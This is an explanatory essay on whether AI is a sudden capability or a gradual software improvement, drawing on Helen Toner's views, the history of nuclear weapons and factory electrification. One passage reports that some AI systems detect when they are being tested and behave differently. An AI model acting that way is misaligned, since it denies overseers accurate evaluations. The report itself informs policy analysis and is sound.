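# Is AI a sudden new capability or a gradual improvement in software? The evidence from war and the economy

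## What Helen Toner argued, and what would count as a jump

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people use their intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter, writing a program or planning a delivery route. Most current systems come from machine learning, in which engineers let an algorithm find patterns in large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules of a task themselves. Companies train the best-known kind, the large language model, first to predict text and then to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

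People who advise governments disagree about whether AI is more like a sudden new capability or a gradual improvement in software, and their advice depends on the answer. A government can acquire a new capability, guard it and try to keep it from its rivals, so it makes sense to ask which country will have it first and how to stop the others. If AI is instead a gradual improvement that spreads through a society and makes many existing things work better, most of the advantage goes to whoever buys it sensibly, trains people to use it and keeps their data in order.

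Helen Toner made the case for gradual improvement early and plainly. In 2019 she helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University in Washington, after working on AI policy for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and spending nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI. Many people know her as one of the four board members of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who voted in November 2023 to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025) is an interview from the month she was settling in as CSET's interim executive director.

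### The argument of 2019

Toner made the argument in July 2019 on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, in the episode *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). She had just testified to the US-China Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. She said such commissions tend to think about AI as they would about a particular rocket or aircraft. She most wanted the members to understand that AI is not a "widget" that the United States can lock inside its borders.

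Robert Wiblin, the host, admitted that he used nuclear weapons as a comparison whenever he had to explain why AI matters to strategy. Toner thought the comparison was poor because nuclear weapons are about as discrete as a technology gets. A discrete capability, in this sense, is one that an actor clearly has or lacks, and that outsiders can identify and count. A rival's intelligence service can try to find out whether a country is able to build a nuclear weapon, how many it has and of which types.

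AI has no equivalent. Toner called it a "big umbrella term for many, many different things", and suggested thinking of it as "gradually improving our software". The question "Is this country using AI in its military systems?" therefore has no clear answer. A navy might use machine learning to pay its sailors, translate intercepted speech or recognise ships in photographs. Any of these would make the answer yes, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how the navy would fight. Toner thought that narrowing the question to autonomous weapons did not solve the problem, because someone would then have to decide whether a land mine or an automated missile defence system counts as one.

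For the same reason, she found it odd to ask who will get AI first. Nobody would ask that about electricity, her preferred comparison. The important questions about such a technology are who uses it, for what, and how widely.

She also suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a sentence to see whether it still makes sense, a test she thought came from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. For example, "China must not get hold of our AI" becomes "China must not get hold of our advanced statistics", and the policy starts to look silly.

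Wiblin then offered a counterexample. During the Second World War, the Allies used the serial numbers on destroyed German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building, and they regarded the method as an advantage. Toner replied that this was more like a specific application, comparable to one trained model or one dataset, and that protecting statistics as a whole would be much harder. She made the same distinction when Wiblin asked whether anyone had ever kept software advances secret for long. Her best example was offensive hacking tools. She said that states guard these tools closely and differ in what they can do with them, but that each technique resembles a single AI model rather than the field of machine learning.

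This concession matters more now than it did in 2019. The substitution test is good evidence that no country can keep the field to itself, but it leaves open whether a country or a company can keep a particular model to itself. A sentence such as "China must not get hold of this model" passes the test quite well. That seemed a small exception in 2019, because researchers shared almost everything they found, but the leading American companies have since stopped publishing how they build their best systems.

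Toner worried that a government that mistakes AI for a widget will restrict the movement of people and put export controls on the technology. Under American law, letting a foreign national work on a controlled technology in an American laboratory counts as sending it abroad, and is called a deemed export. Rocket engineers accept such rules because they can see that a rocket is nearly a missile. She predicted that AI researchers would not accept them, and that the best would leave for Canada, Britain or their home countries. The country would fail to contain the technology and lose some of its ability to develop it.

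Elsa Kania, a colleague of Toner's at CSET who studied the Chinese military, made a similar argument the same year in *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast on which they both appeared. When people asked Kania who was winning the AI race, she would ask whether they meant companies or countries, and whether winning meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) or making the best use of AI throughout an economy. Kania said AI was not "a single capability", but she also thought it had great promise of giving a decisive advantage in future wars.

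Some of what Toner said in 2019 described the technology of the time and is now dated. She called machine learning systems brittle, easy to fool and far from ready for a battlefield. When Wiblin asked her about a "phase shift" to systems with general powers of reasoning, she said this was interesting to read about on the weekends but not part of her day job. The point about counting does not depend on any of that, and would hold for much better systems as long as there were still many different kinds, controlled by many different parties.

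### What Toner has said since

In February, in Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), Toner described a view on which AI soon becomes as clever as people, works on building better AI, and sets off a takeoff that spirals out of control. She called this possible, but "a pretty extreme possibility" that she did not think very likely. She still found it hard to talk about AI as one thing. She thought China was ahead in surveillance because its government wanted surveillance and its public could not object. For military technology over the next few years, she would look at procurement before research, because an American company could be two years ahead of its Chinese counterpart and the Chinese military would still be ahead on the battlefield if it were better at building the weaker product into its systems.

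Toner acknowledged that this advice holds only if the takeoff does not happen. Her interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, raised the argument that deployment hardly matters when every model is out of date within a year. She answered that it depends on how fast one expects progress to be. People who expect a takeoff have reason to care mainly about the most advanced models, while everyone else has reason to care about deployment.

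Her sense of the pace was changing too. Toner (2025) titled a 1 April post in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short". She wrote that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring.

In a talk that spring, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner (2025) raised the most serious qualification of the 2019 picture by asking whether AI systems will remain tools. She urged sceptics to take seriously the idea that they will, since nearly all AI systems and most other technologies work as tools today. Then she gave three reasons for doubt. Engineers assemble a smartphone from parts they understand, but they grow an AI system by running an optimisation process over data and then test it to find out what it does. Some AI systems have begun to detect when they are being tested and to behave differently, unlike a phone being tested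 for water resistance. And there is a great deal of money in systems that can carry out broad, long assignments unsupervised. She suggested a position halfway between tool and mind, in which AI is something like a market or a bureaucracy, a process that keeps going by itself and that one has to understand by what it optimises for.

In the same talk she said that the progress of the previous ten to fifteen years had come from small and medium-sized improvements. She described even the transformer, the 2017 design on which current language models are based, as a big improvement on its predecessors but not a paradigm shift. Taken together, the two claims make "gradually improving our software" look less settled than it did. In the 2019 picture, software is a tool that a person uses when they choose to. Many modest improvements could add up to something that does not fit that description, without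 any single step being a jump.

On 25 September 2025 Toner returned to 80,000 Hours and discussed whether AI is a race. She agreed that the United States and China compete in AI, but said a race has a finish line and coming second is worth nothing. The only candidate she had heard for a finish line was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If that process compounds, whoever starts it first might stay ahead for good. Toner did not think it "at all clear" that this would happen. Systems might get more advanced and spread into more uses while the competition continues indefinitely. She thought it risky to treat the winner-take-all version as obvious, because it makes dangerous trade-offs look sensible.

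She gave a reason for her doubts later that year, in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. She called AI "jagged", a term she took from the business professor Ethan Mollick, because it is very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. If it stays jagged, she argued, an automated researcher that makes ten years of progress in six months is less likely, because the weak spots would hold the rest back. She said rapid progress without such weak spots "could still happen, although it's not my best guess." She also said that the gap between the AI people can test and the AGI they speculate about had shrunk enough within two years for an evidence-based organisation to begin studying it.

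CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about how far AI could automate AI development. The experts agreed on some points and disagreed on others, and their disagreements rested on assumptions that the report is meant to make explicit. Toner emphasised how deep the disagreements go when she discussed the report on a podcast, according to the summary in Web Directions' *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*.

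In 2019 Toner argued, without qualification, that AI is not the kind of thing that one country gets before another. Since 2025 she has held that this is probably still true, unless AI self-improvement turns out to compound.

### Four questions inside one

People who argue over whether AI is a jump or an upgrade often have different questions in mind. At least four are worth separating, because the answer can be yes to one and no to another, even for the same system.

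One question is whether progress went well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. Such a jump is usually called a discontinuity, and its size can be measured in years of normal progress gained at once. For example, if some measure of performance has doubled every year and a new system is eight times better than the last, it has delivered three years of progress at once. The alternative is incremental improvement, in which existing systems get better by degrees.

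Incremental progress can be fast, and assuming that it must be slow is probably the most common mistake in this debate. In her 2025 talk, Toner discussed a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The chart tracks the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon was then doubling about every seven months, so it slightly more than tripled in a year. Toner added that more recent data might show the curve bending upwards. If the doubling time halved to three and a half months, the horizon would grow almost elevenfold in a year, which is two years of progress at the old pace. Nobody could identify a single model as the jump, but a planner who relied on the old curve would be a year behind after one year. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, starts from the METR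 chart and sees "a meaningful inflection point in what is ultimately a long, messy story". That is compatible with Toner's account of small and medium improvements, since enough of them in quick succession will bend the curve.

A separate question is whether there was a threshold effect, meaning a large change in what a system is useful for that results from a small or steady change in how well it performs. For example, a translation program that gets slightly better each year will at some point become good enough for a hospital to rely on, and the hospital will experience that as sudden.

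Another consideration is exclusivity, which is how far, and for how long, a capability stays with the actor who first has it. Without some exclusivity, being first hardly matters. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the shortest gap she had seen was about three months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and its Chinese counterpart from DeepSeek. In September 2025 she estimated that China generally trailed by six to twelve months. Two years earlier she had co-written an article that put the gap at two to three years. She also expected that China could steal an American model if it tried. In *Rising Tide* she argued for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and the point when almost anyone can have it. Even a six-month lead gives defenders time to repair things. Whether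 it also lets the leader do something irreversible to a rival depends on the capability.

The last question, which Toner raised first, is whether outsiders can identify the capability and count it. The United Nations spent about a decade on a possible treaty against autonomous weapons, and she described to Clearer Thinking a problem with the definition it used. The negotiators defined a weapon as autonomous if the system, and not a human, chooses the target. Under that definition, a human still decides if the system sends its proposed targets back to base and an operator who has learned to trust it presses "OK" every time. An inspector would find it very hard to establish how much the operator is deciding. General AI systems raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* pointed out that capabilities may keep growing without "one specific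 moment" at which AGI arrives, and that a technical breakthrough is a separate event from a government adopting it.

The answers differ in practice. One state may have sole use of a secret method of breaking into computers for years, while no outsider can say how many such methods it holds. The reasoning models were a new kind of product, but they stayed exclusive for only about a season. Toner's 2019 argument was mostly about counting, and it covered exclusivity only so far as that follows from counting. She said little about trends and nothing about thresholds, so evidence that AI progress has sped up, however dramatic, does not refute her. A model that let its owner do something important that nobody else managed for several years would be a real problem for her argument.

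### Fifty steps

Threshold effects are easy to underrate because a small change in performance seems like it should have a small effect. In her 2025 talk, Toner spoke of a "capability-reliability gap". A system may do something impressive in a demonstration but be of little use at work if the work requires it to succeed 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the time.

Closing a company's accounts at the end of the month might be a job of fifty steps in which one wrong step spoils the result. If the system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all fifty right is p^50.

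| Reliability per step | Steps right out of 50, on average | Chance that all 50 are right | Length of job that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% | 693 steps |

When the accuracy of each step rises from 95 to 99.9 per cent, the average number of correct steps goes up by about two and a half. An engineer tracking that average would report modest progress on a system that was already good, while the firm's accountant would see the same product go from succeeding once in twelve attempts to succeeding nineteen times in twenty.

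Long jobs are sensitive to errors, so an easy improvement can have a large effect. If a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, adding a check that catches four out of five mistakes cuts its error rate from 5 to 1 per cent. The chance of finishing the job rises from 8 to 61 per cent, with no change to the underlying model. The last column also shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the system manage jobs about ten times as long.

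The calculation simplifies reality in two ways. Real systems sometimes notice a mistake and go back, which makes them better than the table suggests. Their errors are also spread unevenly across jobs. If they were spread evenly, the length of job that a system finishes nine times in ten would always be about a seventh of the length that it finishes half the time. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecast from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the two much further apart. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will complete half of the software tasks that take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 per cent reliability, the predicted length is more like hours or days. A gap that wide means that a system handles some long jobs almost perfectly and others hardly at all. AI then becomes useful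 for some jobs before others, and two firms in the same trade may disagree about whether it is useful yet.

The threshold also depends on the user. A programmer who can test the result in a minute will find a tool useful even if it works only 61 per cent of the time, but 95 per cent may be far too low for an action that nobody can undo.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued publicly about this arithmetic in 2022 and 2023, although the argument began as one about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Two of its examples were three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on both until they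 reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when the scores rose sharply. This alarmed people worried about AI because it suggested that the next model might be able to do something dangerous that the current one showed no sign of.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Multiplication is usually marked all or nothing. As with the fifty-step sum, if a model's chance of getting each piece of an answer right climbs smoothly, its chance of getting the whole answer right stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. When they marked the GPT-3 models' sums by how many corrections each answer needed, the scores improved gradually instead of leaping. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than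 92 per cent of the abilities others had reported as emergent on BIG-Bench, a big public collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a harsh enough score, they could even produce "emergence" in image-recognition systems, which nobody had thought of as showing it.

This is a strong answer to the question about trends, because much of the apparent discontinuity came from how the answers were scored. It is a much weaker argument against thresholds, because the harsh score is often the one that matters. If a bank gets one digit of an account number wrong, the payment doesn't reach the right account, even though the other digits are correct.

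In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later compared models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On several tests, including school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and improved from there. The pattern remained when the researchers used smoother scores, so the scoring method cannot fully explain it. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues asked why forecasts were still so poor if the underlying progress was so regular. For multiple-choice tests, they traced the problem to the wrong answers. A model's score depends on how much probability it puts on each one, and that changes with scale much less predictably than its general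 skill at predicting text.

Some warning is still possible. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task at which they were still guessing. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and the researchers used that point to estimate when it would appear in larger models without the extra training. In the best cases, they could predict this for models trained with four times as much computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimated the same year that the amount used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold annually, so the warning would come about a year ahead.

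## Nuclear weapons: a capability that can be counted

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, and three weeks later it destroyed Hiroshima with another. People who expect AI to arrive as a jump often compare it with the bomb, while Toner used the bomb as the clearest example of a technology that AI does not resemble. By some measures, though, the bomb was hardly a jump.

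### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a discontinuity by subtracting the level the old trend predicted from the new result, then dividing the difference by the trend's yearly progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. The trend predicts 610 today. A new machine that reaches 800 is 190 units above the trend, so at 2 units a year it has arrived 95 years early.

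When a technology improves by percentages, the same calculation can be done in doublings. Explosives are usually rated by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. AI Impacts put early gunpowder at about 0.5 in the year 800 and the best chemical explosive of 1942 at 1.85. That is 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years, or one about every 600 years. Three years later, the Nagasaki bomb rated about 4,500, a further 11.2 doublings. At the earlier pace, those doublings would have taken about 6,800 years.

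AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to 7,000 years. The exact number means little because it depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. It is still more than 3,000 years if we leave out gunpowder, and nearly four million if we assume linear progress. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts illustrated the change with tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

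The first atomic bombs were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to make an explosion. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 at 1920 prices. In 1946, the same explosive power from an atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or about $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project was divided among the nine bombs the United States had built by then. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price leaves out the rest of an ordinary bomb. Nuclear weapons did become cheaper later, and the group estimates a cost of about $400 for the same explosive power from weapons the United States was planning in 2013.

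### How rare such jumps are

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), AI Impacts examined 38 trends. It called a discontinuity large if it equaled at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Twelve of the trends had at least one large and robust discontinuity, and ten events produced all of these discontinuities. The researchers treat the share of trends affected, about a third, as a loose upper limit because they had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Even in this sample, a trend had only about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any given year.

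The other nine events were the first great Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the George Washington Bridge, a giant German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a new superconductor. Several of them mattered very little. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. By the same calculation, the Eiffel Tower was almost 10,000 years early, further ahead of the trend than the bomb, because the height record had barely moved since the pyramids. AI Impacts did not count the tower's jump as robust. Penicillin, by contrast, produced no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis.

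Some of these jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight this way. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, the record speed immediately rose about fourfold. Someone tracking progress in aeroplanes, rather than in ocean crossings, could have predicted the jump.

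Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump worth ten years of progress. Two is a small sample, as Grace says, and the image data covered only two years before the system in question. The study is a useful reminder that large jumps are uncommon but real, though it provides little evidence about AI in particular.

### Hiroshima and Tokyo

Five months before Hiroshima, American bombers burned down nearly sixteen square miles of Tokyo in one night. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the bombing's effects, compared the two attacks in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946).

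| | Hiroshima | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | Average of 93 raids on Japanese cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bombs | 1 atomic | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

Judged by the number of dead, the atomic bombings continued a bombing campaign already under way. The Survey estimated that 210 bombers carrying ten tons of bombs each could have done the same to Hiroshima, and the United States had already sent more bombers than that to Tokyo.

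The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, thinks this comparison makes the bomb look too ordinary. The Tokyo raid killed at most 7 per cent of the people in the districts it hit, while the Hiroshima bomb killed between 26 and 46 per cent of the city's people. People in Tokyo could hear hundreds of bombers coming, and some escaped. In Hiroshima, according to the Survey, the all-clear had sounded 45 minutes before the bomb fell, and nobody took much notice of a few planes. Wellerstein estimates that the same bomb dropped on Tokyo would have destroyed about a third of the area the fire raid did and killed two to four times as many people. Tokyo was also by far the worst of the fire raids, as the last column of the table shows.

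The bomb also changed what air defence could achieve. A defence that shoots down a tenth of every raid can wear out a bomber force within months, but it is close to useless when each plane that gets through can destroy a city. Comparing death tolls alone misses this threshold effect.

### Countries that could build one

Finished bombs are much easier to count than the ability to make them. Specialists say a country has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb but has not done so. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* gives Brazil, Germany and Japan as examples. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) defines a latent state as one with a working plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Ten states have obtained nuclear weapons, and 32 have had latency by this definition at some point.

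Other definitions give different numbers. Fuhrmann's book, according to Sverre Lodgaard's review, separates states that could make only laboratory quantities of bomb material from those that could make enough for a bomb. Thirteen countries got as far as the first stage, ten reached the second, and another ten acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Looser counts can be very misleading, and the political scientist Scott Sagan criticises one of them, a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months.

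The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes the whole range as a continuum, and the physics supports this. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and reaching that level takes around three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a country with an enrichment or plutonium plant may be only a few months from a bomb.

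Iran shows how hard the middle of that range is to inspect. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described a confidential report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iran had told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan the year before but had still not let inspectors in. The agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. So even with nuclear weapons, it may be unclear for months or years whether a country has the capability.

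### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. If any technology has given its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, the atomic bomb should have.

The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, although historians still argue about how much. It did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June or from building its own bomb.

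The case that nuclear weapons gave the Americans a decisive advantage is much better for 1949 than for 1946, because they had very few at first. By the end of their 1946 tests in the Pacific, they had built nine and had four left, according to a count AI Impacts cites. The Survey estimated that the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, so those four were equivalent to about five raids the size of Tokyo's. Germany had fought on through far more bombing than that. By 1949 the American stockpile was well over a hundred.

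The other reason is that the United States would have had to use the bomb, or convince Moscow that it would. The mathematician John von Neumann, who began advising the RAND Corporation in 1948, favoured a preventive war, an idea similar to recent proposals for states to sabotage rivals' AI projects. He was confident that Soviet spies already had many details of the design. A participant in an online discussion of the period, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, thought that the United States probably had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it, but asked to hear from someone who knew the history better. Nobody can settle the question, because the United States never tried to use such an advantage. Still, a four-year monopoly on the most discrete of weapons did not automatically give it control over a rival.

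### How far the comparison with AI holds

The argument for comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that whoever develops it first might gain a lead that nobody can close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, has compared it to a nuclear pile. Adding uranium to a pile does little until it reaches critical mass, when the reaction suddenly runs far faster than the people who assembled the pile can act. AI that improves AI might behave the same way.

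Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that chain reactions don't explain the 7,000-year jump, because older explosives use them too. The bomb was far more powerful because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with no usable source in between, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI. Even if nuclear weapons had improved evenly from the discovery of fission in 1938, they would have made about a thousand years of progress, at the earlier rate, every year. Yudkowsky may still be right about AI, but the history of explosives is not evidence for his view.

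The argument also has a political version. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz summarised Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that America must keep the world "unipolar". Toner thought company leaders had started talking this way because beating China was the one aim people could agree on.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that a lead in AI would bring that kind of power over a nuclear-armed rival. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they consider a country that hopes to use AI to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Its leaders would have to launch hundreds of warheads relying on a system they could not test in advance, and any failure would mean retaliation. They add that North Korea still resists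 pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies are a thousand times larger. But they accept that very fast progress could leave states vulnerable before they had time to adapt, so their argument is weakest in the case that worries Yudkowsky.

The New Mexico test showed the Americans that their bomb worked, and Hiroshima showed everyone else. A country with a commanding lead in AI might have no comparable way to prove it, which would make the lead harder to use as a threat but also easier to hide.

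Warheads are countable partly because each one needs its own uranium or plutonium, which only a few large plants can make. Copying an AI model takes no new material, so a thief who steals one can run as many copies as their computers allow.

Civilian use only partly separates AI from nuclear weapons. *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), notes that the same expertise serves power stations and bombs, so a country can get close to a weapon under cover of a civilian programme. This makes latency, the ability to build a weapon without yet having one, a better comparison for AI than the warhead. Many countries have that ability, it grows by degrees, and inspectors have to judge intentions as well as equipment. The main difference is that a latent state still has to make bomb material and assemble a weapon, and risks being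 caught, while an army can start using a commercial AI model without building anything an inspector would recognise.

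## Electricity, and whether AI is a general-purpose technology of its own

Toner prefers to compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. Economists use that term for a technology that spreads across many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity took about forty years to change how American factories worked, and longer to change armed forces. When the economic gains arrived, they were large and quick enough to look like a jump.

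### Shafts, belts and motors

In 1880 most American factories ran all their machines from a single steam engine or water wheel. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and how leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts and belts ran from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if a different layout would have suited the order of the work better.

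Factories probably began to drive machines with electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison started selling it. Early users generally put a motor where the steam engine had been and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the old shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the weavers worked as they had before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off any group not in use, which typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. Fuel made up at most about 3 per cent of the cost of production, so this saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

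The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, a system called unit drive. The separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same machines as a group, but manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. With the shafts gone, they had room overhead for cranes and skylights, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

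So by 1901 the leading engineers knew what electricity could do for a factory, but most factories took another twenty years to use it that way. The last two columns of the table are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
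| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

These are mostly Devine's figures. The last two electric shares are slightly higher, at 55 and 82 per cent, in Atack and Bateman's horsepower series in *Power in manufacturing*.

Between 1909 and 1919 manufacturers increased their capital by 71 per cent but their output by only 41 per cent. Over the next ten years they increased output by 64 per cent with 8 per cent more capital and 5 per cent fewer hours of work. David and Wright, in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, call this a "remarkable discontinuity". Output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. The electric share of factory power had climbed steadily for thirty years, so the pace of adoption gave no warning of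 the sudden change in electricity's effects.

Electricity probably does not explain all of the rise in manufacturing productivity. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared manufacturing in five countries and questioned whether electrification raised productivity much. German factories adopted electric power about as fast as American ones but remained less productive, apparently because they made poorer use of it. This fits Devine's account, in which electric motors brought little benefit until someone redesigned the factory around them.

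### Why it took forty years

The economist Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In 1987 the Nobel laureate Robert Solow had complained, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that computers were at about the stage electricity had reached around 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed.

His main explanation for the delay was that factory owners had no reason to scrap a steam plant that still worked. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes the passage. Devine adds that other industries had to change first. Toolmakers had to design lathes that could take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest had adapted only 30 per cent of their models. Small firms needed power companies to sell them cheap electricity, which depended on the steam turbine.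 As late as 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity the factories generated themselves. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent its customers motors and did the engineering work for free, because a motor raised productivity only if somebody knew how to use it.

Arithmetic also helps explain the delay. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after half of production has adopted it. If a new method cuts the cost of a product by 30 per cent and a share s of output uses it, the average cost is 1 − 0.3s of what it was. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, slow at first and fastest in the middle, productivity growth peaks when s reaches about 54 per cent. When s is only 5 per cent, productivity grows at about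 a sixth of the peak rate, which is easy to miss among everything else that affects an economy.

This argument could be used to excuse any disappointing technology, since a useless invention would also be missing from the statistics after ten years. David cautioned that the history of electricity did not show that computers must eventually bring a surge, or when one might come.

Other economists doubted that the comparison was fair. Jack Triplett objected that the price of computing had fallen much faster than the price of electricity ever did. David answered that what mattered was how quickly firms could change everything around the new machine. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that information technology became cheaper much faster than electricity had, yet electricity spread faster and more evenly across sectors. This supports David, since a falling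 price was evidently not enough to make a technology spread quickly.

### Electricity at war

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) looked for the same pattern in armed forces. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist who studies technology and the rise of great powers, and Allan Dafoe was then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They thought their colleagues had paid too much attention to weapons such as the nuclear bomb and too little to technologies that improve almost everything an army does.

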